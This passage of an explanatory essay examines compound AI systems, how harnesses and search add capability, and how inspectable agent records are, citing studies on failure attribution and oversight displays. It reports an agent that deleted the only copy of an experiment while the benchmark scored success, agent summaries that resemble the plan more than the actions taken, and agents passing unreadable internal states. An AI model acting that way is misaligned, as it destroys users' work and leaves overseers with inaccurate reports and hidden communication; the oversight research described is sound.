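However, Sutton names learning and search as the two general methods that keep improving with more computation. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 won by searching deeply. Sampling a thousand programs and testing them is also search, as is exploring a tree of proof steps in Lean. The essay therefore gives no reason to expect a single model call to replace these search procedures, though it does give one to distrust a harness that prescribes an expert's approach to the task.

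Defenders of compound systems can also reply that developers can rebuild a system around each new model. *Internalizing Agent Experience into Diffusion Model Weights via On-Policy Context Distillation* (2026) describes a way to do this for diffusion models, which are mostly used to generate images. An agent builds up a library of written skills while the generator's weights stay fixed. Training then builds the skills' effects into the weights. The developers clear the library, and the agent starts a new one around the improved generator. Absorbing the old skills makes room for new ones, which is useful because a long list of skills takes up context and makes it harder for the agent to pick the right one.

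Training can also make a model better at using a harness that remains part of the system. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab tested this in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) with a recursive harness, which keeps a long text outside the model's input. The model writes code that splits the text and sends the pieces to further model calls. Khattab also co-wrote the 2024 essay on compound AI systems.

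The researchers trained models on short tasks, with and without the harness, and then tested them on tasks 2 to 64 times longer. Models trained without the harness often scored higher in training but improved less on the long tasks. With the harness, a longer document was split into more pieces, so each call still received a short, familiar input. A 27B model trained for the harness also scored 26.9% higher in it than the original model and used about half as many tokens. *Recursive Language Models* (2025), which describes an earlier version of the idea, reports that an 8B model made substantial gains after only 48 chip-hours of training on a larger model's traces.

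Rebuilding a system still takes effort, and Sutton warned that time spent building in knowledge by hand is time not spent on general methods. People need to do less of this work if models write the harnesses, as they did for GPT-5.4-mini in the experiment on questions about characters' beliefs. Sutton wanted methods that can make discoveries rather than programs that contain what people have already discovered, and automatic harness-writing arguably qualifies. The Bitter Lesson is therefore a good argument against fixed roles and recipes, but a weak one against sampling, search and tools.

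### When a model can do every step but not the whole

*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* uses a route-finding problem to prove that a harness can compute something the model inside it can't.

Suppose a map shows N places joined by one-way roads, and the task is to find out whether any route leads from one given place to another. A model that can only detect whether a road runs directly from one place to another can still solve this inside a harness. The harness starts a list with the first place and queries the model about roads from each listed place to those not yet listed. It adds each place it finds to the list and stops when there are no new ones. This procedure, breadth-first search, needs at most N² queries.

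The theorem shows that no model with a fixed number of layers can answer the whole question by itself for every map, even if the model's size grows polynomially with the map. A chain of thought doesn't help if its length grows only with the logarithm of the input's length.

The proof assumes that two classes of problems, TC⁰ and NL, are different. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers and a polynomial number of gates can solve. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, such circuits can simulate any transformer (the usual design of language models) with a fixed number of layers. NL contains the problems that a machine can solve with very little memory if it is allowed to guess. Route-finding is among the hardest problems in NL, so if such a transformer could solve it for every map, every problem in NL would also be in TC⁰. Complexity theorists widely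 believe that this is false.

A short chain of thought makes no difference because a circuit could check every possible chain in parallel. With two symbols and ten steps, for example, there are only 1,024. The number of possible chains grows too fast for this argument to cover longer ones, so the theorem doesn't rule out a reasoning model that writes out the search step by step over thousands of tokens. The theorem also concerns every possible map as maps grow without limit, so it doesn't predict where a particular model will start to fail.

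To test the idea experimentally, the researchers put tiny models in search harnesses for two tasks, completing sequences of matching brackets and solving Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing a box through a maze. They then trained models of the same size on the harnesses' traces. These students never matched the harnesses, even with 20 times as many traces or longer training. Larger students did better. On Sokoban, the largest outperformed a harness that backtracked from mistakes. None matched a harness that used A\*, a standard method for finding short paths, but the gap shrank from 65 points to 13 as the students grew.

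Simpler harnesses were easier to absorb. In one, when a verifier flagged a wrong bracket, the harness deleted the last four tokens so that the model could try again. Student models the same size as the original learned to request these deletions themselves. On familiar kinds of sequence they scored up to 97.0%, compared with 99.6% for the original model with a perfect verifier. On unfamiliar kinds they scored 68.0%, compared with 65.0% for the original model without help and 87.3% with the perfect verifier. The students had learned to backtrack but could not reliably detect their own errors.

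Longer reasoning also closed the gap between models with and without a harness in a test on arithmetic with 20 operations. Models trained to write only the first few steps did far worse alone than with a harness that checked each step, but those trained to write 19 or all 20 steps did as well alone as with the harness.

The pattern appeared again with competition mathematics. A harness that made up to 85 calls to Qwen3-1.7B, merging several solutions into one at each stage, solved 43.6% of the problems, compared with about 31% for a single call. After training on the harness's traces, the same model levelled off near 36%. Training recovered most of the gain from harnesses that made only a few calls, but little of the extra gain from larger ones. A 4B model trained on the traces overtook the harness, though a 4B model is also better at mathematics to begin with. The researchers had switched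 off the models' extended reasoning, so a reasoning model might absorb more.

The traces can also be too long to train on. A 39-call harness raised the score of QED-Nano, a 4B model that writes olympiad proofs, from 40.0% to 56.9% on one benchmark. But one complete trace was about 1.5 million tokens, several times more than the researchers could fit in the model's context for training.

In *Harness-Zero*, by contrast, a 9B model kept the benefit of a harness built around the same 9B model. The difference may be that this model still worked in a loop with a command line, where it could take many steps, run code and read the results, whereas the mathematics students had to fit everything into one reply.

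### What has to stay outside the weights

The table separates what training can take over from what a system must still supply.

| Part of the system | What the model can learn | What stays outside |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt recipes and worked examples | Most of their effect | Instructions specific to the current task |
| Planning and reviewing drafts | The habit and the method | Storage for work longer than the context window |
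| Delegation | When to split a task and how | Separate contexts, and the software that runs the subagents |
| Sampling and search | Some of it, through longer reasoning | Further independent attempts |
| Retrieval | When to search and what to ask | New or restricted documents |
| Code execution | What to run and how to respond to errors | The actual run |
| Verification | How to anticipate objections | A verdict the model can't influence |

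Some entries in the last column reflect present limits. For example, larger context windows would reduce the need for separate contexts. Other entries reflect the fact that weights change only through training. Retraining a model every week would shorten the delay in adding new events, but it would be a very expensive replacement for a search engine.

Restricted documents still need a permission check outside the model, because all its users share the same weights. A hospital that keeps patients' records out of the weights can also delete a record without retraining the model.

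A model can sometimes work out what a short program will print, but it can't determine whether a server is running or what a file contains today without checking. In Fugu-Ultra's Terminal Bench task, more training might have taught GPT-5.5 to check which package server had answered its test, but the check would still have required contacting the real machine.

Independent checking is the least clear case, because models can learn to judge their own work well enough to improve it. But a model checking its own answer still tends to repeat the mistakes it made in producing it. A model could also learn to predict whether Lean will accept a proof, so the system could save time by discarding hopeless attempts. Those predictions would sometimes be wrong, so the system would still need to run Lean on any proof it relies on.

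## Are the workings of these systems easier to inspect?

Compound systems leave records that a single model call does not, so some of their workings are easier to inspect. But when a system goes wrong, people and models often fail to find the fault from those records. Many of the strongest systems of 2026 also have few separate parts, which leaves few exchanges between parts to inspect.

Zaharia and colleagues argued in 2024 that developers can control and trust a system of parts more easily than one network. Whether that is true depends on what someone wants to inspect. Suppose a company asks a system which of two suppliers is cheaper. A retriever finds both price lists, one model converts the prices to euros, and another writes a recommendation that names the wrong supplier. A person could look at three things:

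- The messages and tool calls between the parts. These might show that the second model received a price in dollars labelled as euros.
- The evidence for the answer, here the two price lists. Anyone can compare them with the recommendation without knowing how the system works.
- The computation inside each model, which would explain why the first model skipped a conversion.

Building a system from parts exposes the messages between them and can preserve the evidence. The computation inside each model remains as opaque as it would be if the model were used alone. A model can write out its reasons, but the same process generates them, and they may not match what happened inside it.

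### Which agent, and at which step?

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can use the records of multi-agent systems to find faults. Its benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failed attempts by 127 systems to answer practical questions, many of which required web browsing. An algorithm assembled most of the systems, but people carefully designed one, Magentic-One.

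For each failure, three experts labelled the agent responsible and the decisive step, meaning the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would have turned the failure into a success. This took them 84 hours in total, and they were unsure about 15–30% of their labels.

GPT-4o then tried to find the same agents and steps. The table averages its results over both kinds of system, with and without access to the correct answer.

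| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Reading the whole record at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Reading one step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeatedly choosing the half with the mistake | 40.5% | 13.6% |

The best method for identifying the agent that caused a failure was worse than chance at identifying the step that caused it. When the results were aggregated, all three methods correctly identified which agent in Magentic-One caused the most failures, so a developer could learn which part to work on even if most of the individual diagnoses were wrong.

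Newer models do better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 5 identified the right step in 50.8% of records from algorithm-built systems and 35.7% of those from Magentic-One. GPT-4o's best scores had been 25.5% and 8.8%. The new percentages are consistent with test sets of only 63 and 28 records, so they are rough, but the improvement is large.

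Diagnosis was difficult partly because the records contained what each agent wrote but not what it received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged that this made at least 21% of the Who&When failures impossible to diagnose reliably. They collected 220 failures with complete inputs and settings. A model found the step that caused the failure 30% of the time with the full records and 17% with only the agents' outputs. Rerunning the system from suspect steps raised the 30% to 33%.

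One of the three systems in that study was SWE-agent, in which a single agent does all the work. The model found the faulty step in 29.6% of SWE-agent's failures, compared with about 31% for each of the two multi-agent systems. The comparison is rough because the systems did different tasks, but it provides no evidence that dividing work among agents makes faults easier to locate.

### Long records

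Records from current agents are often much longer. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failures averaging 156 steps. In one, an agent planning a trip treated a hotel's nightly price as the price for two nights. A later check corrected the food and activity budget but not the hotel cost. The mistake remained to the end, even though every message was readable.

The best method tested, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, found the exact step at fault in 24.1% of the failures. It named the responsible role in 51.1%, but always naming the role most often at fault in each kind of task would have scored 40.3%. When two people annotated the same record, they chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and 38.1% of the pairs of labels were more than 20 steps apart. Some failures probably have no single obvious origin, so a perfect score may not mean much.

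*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) raises the further problem that the labelled mistakes tend to fall at certain positions in a record. A method can score well by learning those positions, so the paper measures improvement over a baseline that uses position alone.

Training can make a model better at finding mistakes in the records of agent runs. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading models on long runs. The best found the first mistake in 26.8% of software runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs. Scout, a 4B model trained on human labels, did better than all six. When Scout chose among several attempts by the same agent, success on Terminal-Bench rose from 81.8% for a single attempt to 90.2%. The gain on SWE-bench was smaller, from 75.6% to 78.0%. The extra attempts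 used more computation, but Scout also chose better than the leading models did, so the records contained useful information that those models had missed.

### How teams of agents fail

A record is easier to search if you know what kinds of fault to expect. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied seven popular multi-agent frameworks and sorted their failures into 14 kinds. They developed the list from 150 records with human experts, who agreed closely on how to apply it, and then used it to label more than 1,600 records.

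Faults in the system's design or instructions made up 44.2% of the failures, misalignment between agents 32.3%, and poor checking of the result 23.5%. Faults of the first kind support the argument about control, since a developer can rewrite an instruction without retraining a model. But misalignment between agents counts against it, because some of the problems the messages reveal arise only when work is divided among several agents.

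Researchers have since looked more closely at communication. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey, describes a scheme that sorts failed handoffs into four kinds: missing data, references whose meaning drifts, corrupted messages, and work passed to an agent that can't do it. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels for one failure, because the causes often interact, and suggests using the labels to detect problems early. According to *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026), most diagnostic methods still use only the record, without a map of which agents communicate with which.

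Rahman and colleagues used more detailed categories, sorting 6,967 mistakes into 78 types. Invalid actions, such as malformed commands, were the most common, but most resulted from earlier errors in reasoning or planning. The errors that stand out in a log are therefore often not the original ones. Detailed categories are also harder to apply consistently. Two model judges agreed fairly well on the broad family of a mistake (0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement) but poorly on its exact type (0.30).

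### What people notice

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched people use a web-browsing agent that listed its steps and showed screenshots. One participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, but the cart contained only two.

They then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the relevant evidence. Twelve people used it and the original display to judge whether the agent's answers were right. Their accuracy was 77.1% with the new display and 72.9% with the old one. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The new display raised their average confidence in those mistakes from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7.

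*From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports better results with a display that arranges a coding agent's steps as a tree. Twenty people answered 95% of questions correctly with the tree, in 44 seconds on average, compared with 76% and 100 seconds with ordinary logs. But these were multiple-choice questions about short stretches of a record. A good display seems to help people answer a specific question they already have, which is easier than noticing that something is wrong.

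Their system also lets a user go back to an earlier step and branch from there. One user's agent had built a web application in the wrong visual style. The user returned to the point just before development began, kept the decisions about features, and told the agent to agree on a style first. Starting again from a single prompt would have lost that work.

Many users read only the agent's closing summary. In the 5,851 real coding sessions covered by *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026), these summaries mentioned about one action in eleven. A summary should leave most actions out, so this isn't a fault in itself. More worryingly, the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its summary tended to resemble the plan instead of what it had done. The log of tool calls doesn't have this problem, because the harness records it, not the agent.

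A citation tells a reader where to check a claim, but the source may not support it, and the agent may have missed a better one. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared three kinds of summary, people found errors most often with the list of requirements, less often with a short summary with citations, and least often with a flowchart of the process. One participant in the later study said they could check particular facts but not whether the agent's search had been complete.

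### Replacing one part

Separate parts also let researchers inspect a system by replacing a part and measuring what changes, which requires no reading. In *CAFE*, Lukassen, Weisser and colleagues (2026) built 18 versions of a question-answering system from three retrieval settings, three models and an optional final step that did nothing. They ran every version on 50 HotpotQA questions and had another model grade the answers from 0 to 2.

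Adding a retriever raised the average grade from 0.75 to 1.48, and having a model re-rank the passages raised it to 1.71. The choice of model mattered much less overall, but more without retrieval, when the smallest model averaged 0.36 and the largest 1.13. The dummy step had no measured effect, as it should have. A developer can learn from this kind of experiment which part to work on, but not why the system got a particular question wrong.

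### Do the strongest systems keep their parts visible?

Most of the leading systems put one large general model in a thin harness. OpenAI's 372 mathematical results came almost entirely from one agent given one prompt. In such a system, the planning, drafting and criticism happen mostly inside the model, and the harness records only the model's tool calls and the text it writes. Training moves even more of the work inside the model. In *Harness-Zero*, a stronger model reviewed a small model's actions and rewrote the bad ones, so each correction was visible. Once the small model had learned the procedure, it worked without the reviewer, and there were no corrections to read.

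Fugu contains separate models, and Sakana AI lets customers exclude particular models or providers, which gives them a form of control. But the faster version chooses among the remaining models without writing any text, so there is no written reason to inspect. Customers can currently infer something about the choice from the price, which depends on the most expensive model used, but from January 2027 the price will be the same whichever models it uses. Fugu-Ultra's plans are in ordinary language, so they would be much easier to audit.

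Some researchers have removed the readable messages between agents. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) introduced LatentMAS, in which agents pass one another their internal working memory instead of text. The paper reports better accuracy, lower token use and faster generation than in teams whose agents communicate in text. This is plausible because turning a model's internal state into text takes time and discards information. But without the text, people can't read what the agents pass to one another. If the efficiency gain holds up in larger systems, developers will have to give up some performance to keep the messages readable.

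Researchers can sometimes learn more from a model's internal states than from its answers. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activations of small models as they processed the Who&When records. In the records from algorithm-built systems, a 7B Qwen model named the step with the mistake at most 14.3% of the time, while a classifier using its activations found it 47.6% of the time. The classifier may have learned partly from where mistakes usually occur. It also needs the model's activations, which outside developers can get from an open model but generally not from the closed models that a system like Fugu calls.

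### Evidence that doesn't require an explanation

A defender of compound systems can reply that users often don't need to understand how a system reached its answer. They need evidence that the answer is right and that the system did no damage while producing it. Test results, proof checks and logged actions can provide some of this evidence even when the model's reasoning is unreadable. For example, Lean confirmed Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, when nobody could yet explain the whole proof.

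Reading the logs can also reveal harm that a test of the final result would miss. In one run that Rahman and colleagues studied, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The agent finished its task and the benchmark counted the run as a success, so the loss was visible only in the log of the agent's actions.

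A simple pattern search can find irreversible commands without anyone reading the whole log. Of the 355,942 actions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich examined, 0.3% matched a pattern for such commands, which include recursive deletions. A harness could hold these commands for a person's approval before running them, even if nobody knows why the model proposed them. It would still miss harmful commands that look routine, such as one that overwrites a file with the wrong contents.
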